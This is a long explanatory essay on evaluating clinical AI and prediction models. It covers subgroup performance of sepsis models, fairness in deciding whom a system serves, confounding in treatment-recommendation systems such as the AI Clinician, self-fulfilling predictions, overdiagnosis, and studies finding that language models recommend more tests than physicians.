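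Age made a much bigger difference than race in a test at three hospitals around Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the standard version of the model without showing its scores to clinicians, and used the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests as a starting point. Sensitivity was between 57% and 63% in every racial group, but the youngest and oldest patients had very different results:

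| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations with sepsis | 54 of 7,647 | 550 of 7,808 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 68% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 23% | 14% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The model missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases in young patients, although its AUC was higher for them than for old patients. Both can be true because the AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients within each age group. Young patients with sepsis mostly scored higher than other young patients, but often still below the threshold of 25. Using a single threshold for all ages is therefore a likelier cause of the missed cases than a lack of training examples, though the model may have had few because young people rarely get sepsis. A lower threshold for young patients would detect more cases but also raise more false alarms.

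*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) points out that when a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect test can't have the same sensitivity, specificity and share of correct alerts in both. Someone has to choose which of these matters most. The paper favours equal rates of missed diagnosis, even where the disease is rarer in one group. This is a sensible priority for sepsis, because its rarity among 25-year-olds doesn't make it less dangerous for those who have it.

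### Whether to use such a system

Vandersluis and Savulescu distinguish three options for a system that works badly for some patients. Developers can delay it until it works for everybody, release it for everybody now, or release it only for the groups in which it works well. In the worked example, clinicians would continue to see any patient for whom the system is not available:

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total |
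|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Use for everybody | 5,400 | 2,000 | 7,400 |
| Use for group A only | 5,400 | 1,000 | 6,400 |

If the only choice is between the first two, the argument for using the system is that it prevents 2,600 errors, and an error is just as bad for a patient in group A as for anyone else. Patients who did not know which group they belonged to would choose the system, because it would lower their risk of an error from 10% to 7.4%.

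Patients in group B can reply that they often do know, and that their own risk doubles so that other people's can fall. The objection is stronger if group B is already worse off. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) discuss two versions of it in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, mainly in relation to hiring. Benjamin Eidelson argues that allocating opportunities by predicted success tends to reproduce existing inequalities. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that it is unfair for the same people to lose out repeatedly, even if the decisions are accurate overall. The care-management algorithm illustrates Eidelson's point in medicine, since patients who had received less care in the past were less likely to be offered extra help.

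One way to weigh these claims is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which Vandersluis and Savulescu adopt. On this view, benefits to worse-off people count for more, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh them. Using the system for everybody prevents 3,600 errors in group A and causes 1,000 more in group B. Using it for everybody is therefore better than delay unless an error in group B counts for more than 3.6 times as much as one in group A.

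Selective use avoids this dilemma because it produces the fewest errors in total and leaves group B no worse off than before. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend it with the example of a program from the University of Cambridge that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. Its developers used data on almost a million women and left out men, who get the disease about a hundredth as often. Withholding the program from women until it worked for men would have harmed many women without helping any men.

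Melanoma is a harder case, since data on dark-skinned patients may be scarce partly because of past injustice. Critics may say that selective use gives the benefit first to people who were already better off. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that dark-skinned patients should have some priority, but argue that delay is a poor way to provide it. They would offer these patients easier access to specialists and require developers to collect the missing data urgently. In the worked example, the hospital should have the capacity for this, because the system would relieve clinicians of 90% of their cases.

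The system's performance in group B should be compared with the care that group would otherwise get, not with the system's performance in group A. A system that errs in 6% of cases in group A and 9% in group B still makes fewer errors than clinicians in both groups, so withholding it from group B because of the inequality would only cause more errors. Vandersluis and Savulescu likewise think that a program that checks skin for disease but raises many false alarms in dark-skinned patients should be available to them if it does them more good than harm, along with information about how accurate it is for people like them.

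In practice, it can be hard to tell who belongs to group B. The patients for whom a system fails may not share a race, sex or age, and software that tries to recognise unfamiliar cases is often unreliable. Imperfect sorting can still be worthwhile. Suppose the hospital sends 80% of group B to clinicians, but also 10% of group A by mistake. There would be 5,760 errors in group A and 1,200 in group B, or 6,960 in total. Compared with using the system for everybody, this means 800 fewer errors in group B and 360 more in group A. Group B still does slightly worse than under delay.

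Selective use also weakens the incentive to build a system that works for everyone, because a company that can sell a product for the majority may never extend it to the rest. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for leaving a group out, and that the developer carries out its plan to include that group. Some groups may be too small for such a plan ever to succeed.

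The law often protects people from different treatment on grounds such as race or sex. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn that in many jurisdictions this may favour offering a system to everybody or nobody, even where selective use would be safer. *Generalization* (2024) adds the ethical concern that selecting patients by social rather than biological categories could repeat the exclusion of people whom medicine has already neglected.

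Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by deciding when to use a model based on what causes its errors. If a model that reads scans fails on images from older scanners, the hospital can leave those images to radiologists without asking about anyone's race. A hospital where a sepsis model performs badly can decline to use it. Such rules may still affect one racial group more than others, and the hospital would need to record patients' race to find out.

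Selective use does not help when patients compete for limited places, as they did in the care-management programme. Those patients all have to be on the same list, so the remedy is to change what the algorithm predicts. Selective use is also impossible if nobody can identify the patients for whom a system fails. In that case, Vandersluis and Savulescu would delay the system until it works reasonably well for those patients. In the worked example, a delay means accepting 3,600 more errors in group A to prevent 1,000 in group B. This is hard to justify unless group B is already much worse off or the delay will be short.

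## Choosing treatments: predicted risk and actual benefit

The care-management algorithm was meant to find patients who needed help, but it predicted their costs. Even a perfect prediction of need would not have shown whom the programme would help most, because some very sick patients gain little from extra appointments and some healthier ones gain a lot. The same difficulty affects every choice of treatment, because the system has to compare what would happen to the same patient under each option, rather than establish one fact about the patient as a diagnosis system does.

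### Risk and benefit

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 courses of a drug that prevents strokes, and 2,000 patients who could take it:

| | Patients | Strokes if untreated | Strokes if treated | Strokes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 380 (38%) | 20 |
| Type B | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 70 (7%) | 80 |

A good risk model will rank every type A patient above every type B patient. If the hospital treats the patients at highest risk, all the drug goes to type A patients and prevents 20 strokes, whereas giving it to type B patients would prevent 80. The model's predictions are correct, so more training data would not help. The hospital needs to know how much the drug would change each patient's risk, but the model estimates only the risk itself.

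Risk is still a good guide when a treatment removes about the same fraction of everyone's risk. If the drug prevented a quarter of strokes in both types, treating type A would prevent 100 strokes and treating type B about 38. Guidelines that offer statins to people above a certain risk of heart attack make sense on roughly this assumption. The assumption fails in the table, where the drug prevents 5% of strokes in type A and 53% in type B, perhaps because most strokes in type A have a cause that the drug doesn't affect.

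Doctors call a test prognostic if it estimates a patient's risk, and predictive if it estimates how much a particular treatment would change that risk. In the notation used earlier, let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without the drug and Y(1) the outcome with it, where 1 now means a stroke. The benefit for patients with features l is then

E[Y(0) | L = l] − E[Y(1) | L = l].

A risk model trained on past records estimates neither of these averages unless doctors treated all such patients alike. If a random half of the type B patients in those records had taken the drug, the model would estimate a type B patient's risk at 11%, which is too low for those who don't take the drug and too high for those who do.

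### Why past records mislead

An obvious way to estimate benefit is to look up how similar patients fared with and without a treatment. But doctors usually had a reason for treating some patients and not others, and the reason often affects the outcome too. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Take a drug that prevents a fifth of deaths among both severely and mildly ill patients, and doctors who give it mainly to the severely ill:

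| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 368 (37%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

In the totals, the drug appears to more than double the risk of death. This is misleading for the same reason as in the example of the two clinics, but here the doctors' judgement causes the imbalance.

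If the records include severity, a program can compare treated and untreated patients of similar severity and get the right answer. But doctors often react to something nobody wrote down, such as how grey or confused the patient looked. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stresses that no statistical test can establish whether the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers have to rely on people who know the disease to judge this.

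Even complete records don't help if doctors treated every severely ill patient, because then there are no untreated patients to compare them with. Gottesman and colleagues had this problem when they applied a standard reinforcement-learning method to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The resulting program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the program favoured an option doctors had hardly ever tried over one with poor results.

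Other choices by the researchers changed the advice too. When ventilation was the only treatment the program could choose, it chose it noticeably more often than doctors did, apparently because it had no other option for patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors. In another test, the researchers sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and repeated the sorting from four random starting points. The new programs recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time, although the data and method were the same.

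A randomised trial avoids confounding by indication because chance decides who gets the treatment. A program that learns from ordinary records has to compare patients whose treatments were far from randomly chosen.

### The model that rated asthma as protective

Confounding can also make a dangerous condition look harmless. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

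Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than other patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Suppose 6% of them die with intensive care, but 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records will estimate their risk at 6%. A hospital that uses this estimate to decide whom to send home will take away the treatment that kept their risk low.

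Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the fault, because those patients went to intensive care too. Correcting the model might make it look slightly less accurate on those records.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older, simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't inspect the networks for similar problems. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

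Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a model that shows the effect of each feature as a separate graph. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a less readable modern method, so the readable model was no less accurate on these data. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw a graph that looks wrong. However, the graph doesn't show whether a low risk comes from the disease or from the treatment, so an expert could miss a misleading pattern that looks medically plausible.

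### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, the sepsis system described at the start, does try to compare treatments. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used intensive-care records to estimate how patients' conditions change after different doses of fluid and vasopressors. Every four hours, the program assigns a patient to one of 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses to maximise the chance of survival at 90 days. Its developers reported that its choices had a higher expected value than the doctors' and that, in a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

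The second result could occur even if the system's advice were useless. Suppose 10% of straightforward patients and 40% of complicated ones will die whichever of the usual doses they get. The system recommends a standard dose for everyone, and doctors give that dose to 80% of the straightforward patients and 20% of the complicated ones. With 1,000 patients of each kind, 16% of those who received the recommended dose will die, compared with 34% of the others. Developers still rely on such comparisons. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes a later system, tested on the records of nearly 11,000 patients, whose main result was again that patients did better when their care matched its recommendations.

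The first result came from importance sampling, a method that estimates how a new policy would perform by giving extra weight to past patients whose treatment happened to match it. Gottesman and colleagues explain that a patient's stay can involve up to 20 decisions, and that in the basic version of the method one mismatch excludes the patient. Their patients had 13 decision points on average. If doctors had chosen the recommended dose half the time, independently at each point, only one patient in about 8,000 would match throughout, or about two of the 19,275. More refined versions use more of the data but introduce their own biases. Another approach, which predicts outcomes with a model of how patients respond, gave a value of about 70, although a policy under which nobody died would score only 50. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote this warning, which came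 out five months before their system.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of never giving either treatment usually outscored the doctors in the developers' own results. They suspected that the scoring left out hard cases. If a patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors but hardly against a program that would have acted differently.

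They also objected to the four-hour windows. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a doctor can restore it with a vasopressor, all within one window. The averaged data may then look as though the doctor gave the drug to someone with normal blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the never-treat policy scored well because it was evaluated only on patients who had received neither treatment, and these were the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician did not have this advantage, because on average it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also pointed out that the critics' attempt to reproduce the system used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

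The last point is fair, and it weakens the conclusion the critics drew from their own version. But by the developers' own explanation of the never-treat score, the method can make a terrible policy look good if the patients who match it are unusually healthy. The AI Clinician's higher average doses make this less likely but don't rule it out. The developers also said they had restricted the program to fairly common decisions. In just over two thirds of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended doses, so in nearly a third the advice rested on the choices of 5% of doctors or fewer.

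*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) supports the worry about four-hour windows. The study used records of intensive-care patients on insulin. When a blood-sugar reading and the doctor's response to it fell in the same window, a commonly recommended way of processing the data reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases, so the reading looked like a result of the insulin.

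They then tested the consequences on 30 simulated patients with diabetes. Programs that learned from the original, irregularly timed data mostly did better than the simulated clinician who had generated the data. Programs that learned from four-hour windows all did worse than that clinician, although the usual evaluation on past data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. Simulated insulin dosing is simpler than treating sepsis, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a program can pass a test on the misleading data it learned from and still fail in use.

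The remedy is to test the advice on patients under controlled conditions, but few researchers have done so. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning in health care. Three included a prospective trial in people, and 45 relied entirely on past data. The developers of the AI Clinician wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They have since shown its recommendations to off-duty intensive-care doctors. The next step, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, is a study with 64 participants that would run the program at the bedside in four intensive-care units, to prepare for a large randomised trial. Its registry entry lists it as not yet enrolling.

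Advice that is good on average on past data may still be poor where doctors most need it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated another sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but it performed significantly worse in complex cases, where other illnesses and conflicting information make the choice uncertain. The AI Clinician has a further weakness in such cases because it considers only the patient's current state, not how they got there. Habli and colleagues note that it might therefore recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor doses that few doctors would make.

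There is still a good case for learning from records, because a trial usually tests one rule on everybody, and the rule may suit only some of them. *OVISS*, a reinforcement-learning study, looked for the best time to start the vasopressor vasopressin in septic shock. The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, also titled *OVISS*, mentions a common criticism of earlier vasopressin trials: in practice doctors reserve the drug for particular, very sick patients, so a more individual approach might show benefits that the trials missed. Records can suggest such an approach, and a new trial can then test it.

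### Predictions that make themselves true

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, those predictions influence the outcomes that researchers use to check them. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die soon, so her doctors withhold a burdensome treatment that would have helped her. She then dies, and the prediction counts as correct.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital that has been giving it to everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours are growing slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from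 the patients who would benefit more.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's measured accuracy. Take 500 patients with each kind of tumour, and suppose radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing ones:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
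| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Under the new policy, a hundred more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. Its AUC rises because withholding treatment from patients who already had the worse outlook widens the gap in outcomes between the two groups. In the terms used earlier, the new policy is interventionally harmful to patients with fast-growing tumours.

Conversely, a model's measured accuracy can fall because the model works well. Suppose 500 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack, another 500 have a 10% risk, and nobody is taking a preventive drug. The hospital then gives the drug to the high-risk group, whose risk falls to 12%. This prevents 90 heart attacks, but the two groups now have similar risks, so the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model even though its use was preventing nearly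 half of all heart attacks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results of this kind for a simple setting. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and only one group now gets the treatment. The mix of patients stays the same. If the change in treatment affects outcomes, a change in AUC then has these meanings:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
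|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

High accuracy after deployment therefore shows that the model can still rank patients by how they will fare under current practice, but not that current practice is good for them or better than what came before. High accuracy before deployment doesn't rule out harm either, because the conditions for harm in the proof don't depend on it. Simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models even with ordinary treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

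A different measure, calibration, would have shown that something was wrong in the radiotherapy example. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. After the change, the model still predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. A hospital could easily misread this as a sign that the model needed updating. Retraining it on the new data would lower the prediction to 20% and restore its calibration, but the patients would still go without radiotherapy.

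Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every group of patients either the treatment has not changed or the change has not affected the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes slightly too far, because a hospital might use the model to stop giving radiotherapy to patients who do not benefit from it. Those patients' survival would be unchanged, and they would avoid the side effects.

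Real hospitals rarely fit these assumptions. Doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and a model's AUC can also fall because the new patients differ from those in the training data. The researchers recommend giving the model to a random selection of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is less reliable, since other things may have changed at the same time.

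### Treatment advice based on randomised trials

Developers can avoid much of this trouble if they have data from a trial that randomly assigned the treatment. The American company Artera sells a test for prostate cancer that combines digital images of a patient's biopsy with clinical information. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1,137 men from two trials in Britain's STAMPEDE programme. The men had high-risk cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. All received long-term hormone therapy, and the trials randomly assigned some to also receive abiraterone, an expensive drug with considerable side effects.

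The program gave each man a score based on his biopsy images, age, tumour stage and level of PSA, a protein in the blood. A threshold fixed in earlier work then split the men into two groups. These are the shares who were alive after five years without the cancer having spread:

| | Men | Without abiraterone | With abiraterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 268 | 62% | 81% |
| Score below the threshold | 869 | 82% | 84% |

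Because treatment was assigned at random, the difference within each row estimates the drug's benefit. For every 100 men treated, about 19 more in the first group and about two more in the second reach five years without spread or death. Treating all 268 men in the first group would prevent about 51 bad outcomes, and treating the other 869 as well would prevent only about 17 more.

Here, unlike with types A and B, the men at higher risk also benefited more. The risk score alone could not have shown this. The test was originally used to estimate risk, and the comparison within the trials showed that it also identified the men whom abiraterone helps most.

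This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician, but it has limits. The researchers did the analysis after the trials had ended, and some of them work for Artera. If the drug worked equally well in both groups, a difference in benefit this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The results for men below the threshold are compatible with anything from a useful benefit to slight harm. The study shows whom the drug helps, but it can't show how doctors and patients would act on the test result, because no one randomly assigned doctors to use the test or do without it. Like any trial, it also can't show how many individual men did worse because of the drug.

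Artera also offers a prediction of whether men with less advanced cancer will benefit from short-term hormone therapy, and says that US clinical guidelines recommend it. The test that Artera (2026) launched in June for cancer that has already spread is instead prognostic. It estimates each patient's risk to help with planning treatment. That can be useful, but a doctor who has only this estimate is like the hospital with 1,000 courses of the stroke drug. She knows which patients are most likely to do badly, but needs other evidence to tell which of them a stronger treatment would help.

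### When the patient's goals decide

Even exact knowledge of the benefits would not settle every choice of treatment. Suppose an operation relieves back pain within a year in 75% of patients and physiotherapy does so in 70%, but the operation takes six weeks to recover from. A system trained to maximise pain relief will recommend the operation to everybody. Someone whose job involves heavy lifting may accept six weeks of recovery for a slightly better chance of relief, while someone who cares for a disabled husband may not. Both choices would be reasonable, even if the two patients had identical scans.

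In the Los Angeles Times in 2026, the physicians James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel describe a retired teacher whose AI symptom checker had flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that there was only one correct choice. But the patient most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication with monitoring suited those goals better, and the medical evidence supported it too. Weinstein and Gurel give low-risk prostate cancer as another example, since patients can choose between surgery, radiation and careful monitoring. They estimate that about a quarter of US health spending involves decisions in which patients' preferences make a meaningful difference.

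Weinstein, who works at Microsoft, and Gurel go further and argue that AI cannot address what matters most to a patient. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a program can ask about a patient's priorities and take the answers into account. But a program cannot work out those priorities from scans and blood tests, and many patients have not decided what they want until somebody asks. A system that recommends a single best treatment without asking makes that decision for them, just as a fixed threshold sets how many false alarms to accept for one more detected cancer.

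Many men considering abiraterone face this kind of choice. A man whose score is below the threshold can expect the drug to raise his chance of being alive at five years without the cancer having spread from about 82% to 84%. Men with the same score may disagree about whether that gain is worth the side effects.

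## Extra tests and treatments added up over many patients

A man deciding about abiraterone can weigh a small gain against known side effects. Most of what AI systems recommend is more routine, such as another blood test or a precautionary scan. A doctor reviewing these recommendations one patient at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, but over many patients they can do more harm than good because the false alarms and needless treatments add up.

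### False alarms and incidental findings

Suppose a system screens 100,000 people for a cancer that 0.5% of them have, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Ill | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 alarms are correct, or about one in twelve, because healthy people outnumber ill ones 199 to one. If 10% of the 100,000 had the cancer, there would be 9,000 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones, so two in three would be correct. A hospital that tries out a system on patients whom doctors already suspect of having cancer, and then runs it on everybody, should expect a much larger share of the alarms to be false than in the trial.

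Suppose a scan clears four fifths of the 4,975 healthy people, and the other 995 have a biopsy, which causes a serious complication in 1% of cases. About ten healthy people then suffer a serious complication, although each biopsy was a sensible precaution and each healthy person who joined the screening faced only about a one in 10,000 risk.

The scans also use up capacity. A hospital that can fit in 100 extra scans a week would need about a year to follow up the 5,425 alarms. If it has no room for extra scans, each follow-up scan delays another patient's. That patient may never have had contact with the system, so a study that follows only the people screened will not count the delay. In ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, Dean Ariel, an Israeli family doctor who studies medical AI, says that all excess medicine takes the place of good medicine that doctors could have practised.

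Tests also turn up things nobody was looking for, which doctors call incidental findings. Ariel's example is a needless MRI scan of the back that shows a bulging disc. Many people without pain have one too, but the finding can frighten the patient and lead to more tests and even treatment. Repeating the scan might help with a false alarm, but it won't help here because the disc is in fact bulging.

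### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means correctly finding a condition that, left undetected, would never have caused symptoms or shortened the patient's life, either because it was not getting worse or because the patient would have died of something else first. Whether a finding counts as overdiagnosis therefore depends on the patient as well as the disease. The same slow-growing tumour could be overdiagnosis in a patient of 85 and a timely discovery in one of 50.

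A biopsy will usually show that a patient with a false alarm does not have the disease. When a patient is overdiagnosed, the biopsy confirms the disease and she goes on to have treatment that cannot help her, though she may well believe that the test saved her life.

If 100 of the 450 correct alarms in the example were overdiagnoses, at most 350 people could benefit, but sensitivity would still be 90%. Training can make the problem worse, because a program that learns from biopsy results learns to find whatever a pathologist calls cancer, including cancers that would have done no harm.

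Nobody can observe what a treated cancer would have done without treatment, so researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups. The best way is to assign women at random to several rounds of screening or to none, then stop screening and follow both groups for many years. Suppose when screening stops, doctors have found 1,000 cancers in the screened group and 800 in an equally large unscreened group. Some of the 200 extra cancers would have surfaced later without screening. If the unscreened group then has 120 more new cancers than the screened group over the following years, about 80 of the 200 were probably overdiagnosed.

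This calculation works only if the second group stays unscreened. If those women are offered mammograms when the trial ends, some of their harmless cancers will be found too, and the difference will shrink. Even a good estimate can be reported as very different percentages. For example, 80 cancers are 8% of all those found in the screened group by the end of screening, but 40% of the extra ones.

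MASAI, the Swedish trial, screened both of its groups, so it can show whether the AI program adds to overdiagnosis but not how much overdiagnosis mammography itself causes. Later screening rounds would help show how many of the trial's extra cancers were overdiagnosed, because women whose cancers the program had merely found early should have fewer left to find. But a harmless cancer that two radiologists miss in one round may be found in the next, so even if the two groups' totals eventually evened out, the program might still have brought some overdiagnosis forward.

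### Small effects on many people

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that many people at a small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at a high risk. In his example, the risk of Down's syndrome was very low for the baby of any one mother under 30, but these mothers had about half of all affected babies because they had most of the babies. He concluded that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person in it.

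The same is true of harm. Rose warned that when each person can expect only a small benefit, a small risk may outweigh it. He cited a trial in which the cholesterol drug clofibrate seemed to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. A doctor with 50 patients on such a drug would see one of these deaths every 20 years on average, and would have little reason to blame the drug.

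Small costs add up too. According to *Choosing Wisely Identifies 600 Low Value Care Services in the U.S*, care that does patients little good costs the United States $76 billion to $101 billion a year. Yet of the 626 such services that American doctors' societies identified, 45.4% cost less than $200 each.

A small risk of death, such as the one from clofibrate, adds up to serious harm across many patients, because some of them will die. Trivial harms such as a sore arm or a wasted morning arguably don't add up in this way, so a thousand needless blood tests may not be as bad as one death.

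### Whether AI systems recommend too much

In October 2026, two medical journals published studies that seem to disagree about whether language models recommend too much care. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes the study in *NEJM AI*, in which Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems 200 real notes from American outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a care plan, which the researchers compared with the treating physician's recorded plan. They priced every test and referral at 2026 rates for Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people.

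TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* gives the averages per visit for the 20 general-purpose systems. The referral figures here are what remains after subtracting tests from the total:

| | Physicians | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

The cheapest system averaged $209 and the most expensive $599. Systems built for medicine were no less prone to recommending extra tests and treatments than the others. The average difference of $217 per visit would come to $217 million over a million visits.

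Physicians had ordered no tests in 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). The AI systems added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits. They often recommended a standard set of blood tests, including a comprehensive metabolic panel, which usually has 14 measurements. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a measurement so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. If the 14 results were independent, a healthy person would have a 51% chance of at least one abnormal result. The true figure is lower because some measurements tend to rise and fall together, but the panel will still give many healthy people an abnormal result that someone has to explain.

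Telling the systems to keep costs down lowered the cost of the care they recommended. But Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* reports that even with the strictest instructions, this care cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians', or about $136 a visit. Aran warns of "defensive medicine at scale", referring to doctors who order tests for fear of lawsuits.

The models appear much more restrained in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* study. Ariel and colleagues based it on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against needless care. For each recommendation, they wrote ten cases in which the patient did not need the test or treatment and five in which the patient did, as UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* explains. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture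 does not need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may. Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 225 cases three times.

The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of the answers where the patient didn't need it, and wrongly advised against care in 0.6% of those where the patient did. For eight of the 15 recommendations, they made no unnecessary suggestions. The Jewish Chronicle reports much higher rates for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in low-risk patients, at 28.3%, and for ultrasound scans of small thyroid nodules that doctors had found by chance, at 42.8%. With 180 answers on each topic, ECGs account for 51 of the study's roughly 146 unnecessary recommendations and ultrasounds for 77. Across the other 13 topics combined, the rate was below 1%.

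Some of these errors are debatable. Most of the ECG recommendations were for patients with palpitations, for whom doctors often order an ECG. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about when a small nodule needs an ultrasound, so a model that follows one can be wrong by the standard of the other. The choice of model also matters. Guy Laban, who led the study with Ariel, said that on the same cases one model recommended needless testing less than 10% of the time and another did so 80% of the time.

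### Why the two studies look so different

Each case in the *Annals* study concerned a single test or treatment, whereas a model that writes a whole care plan has many chances to add one. If a model has a 5.4% chance of recommending each of 20 tests that a patient does not need, and these chances are independent, 67% of its plans will contain at least one needless test. That is within the range for visits where physicians had ordered none, so the same model could plausibly have produced both results.

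The studies also used different standards of comparison. The *NEJM AI* study compared the models with physicians' actual orders, so every additional test raised the models' costs whether or not it was useful. Physicians are also an imperfect standard. HealthDay's *Greater Physician Knowledge Linked to Lower Use of Low Value Services* (2026) describes a study of 898,365 Medicare patients, which found that those whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a test of medical knowledge were less likely to receive any of 25 low-value services. The models might therefore have looked more or less expensive if compared with a different sample of physicians.

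Ariel and colleagues instead compared the models with published advice, and wrote the cases so that the right answer would be clear. This is a fairer test of whether a recommendation is unnecessary, but probably an easier one. Choosing Wisely has publicised its advice since 2012, so the models may have learned that advice without learning to avoid unnecessary care in general. Real notes are also less tidy than the test cases. According to *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), another AI system graded the answers, then doctors checked the results and settled the disputed cases.

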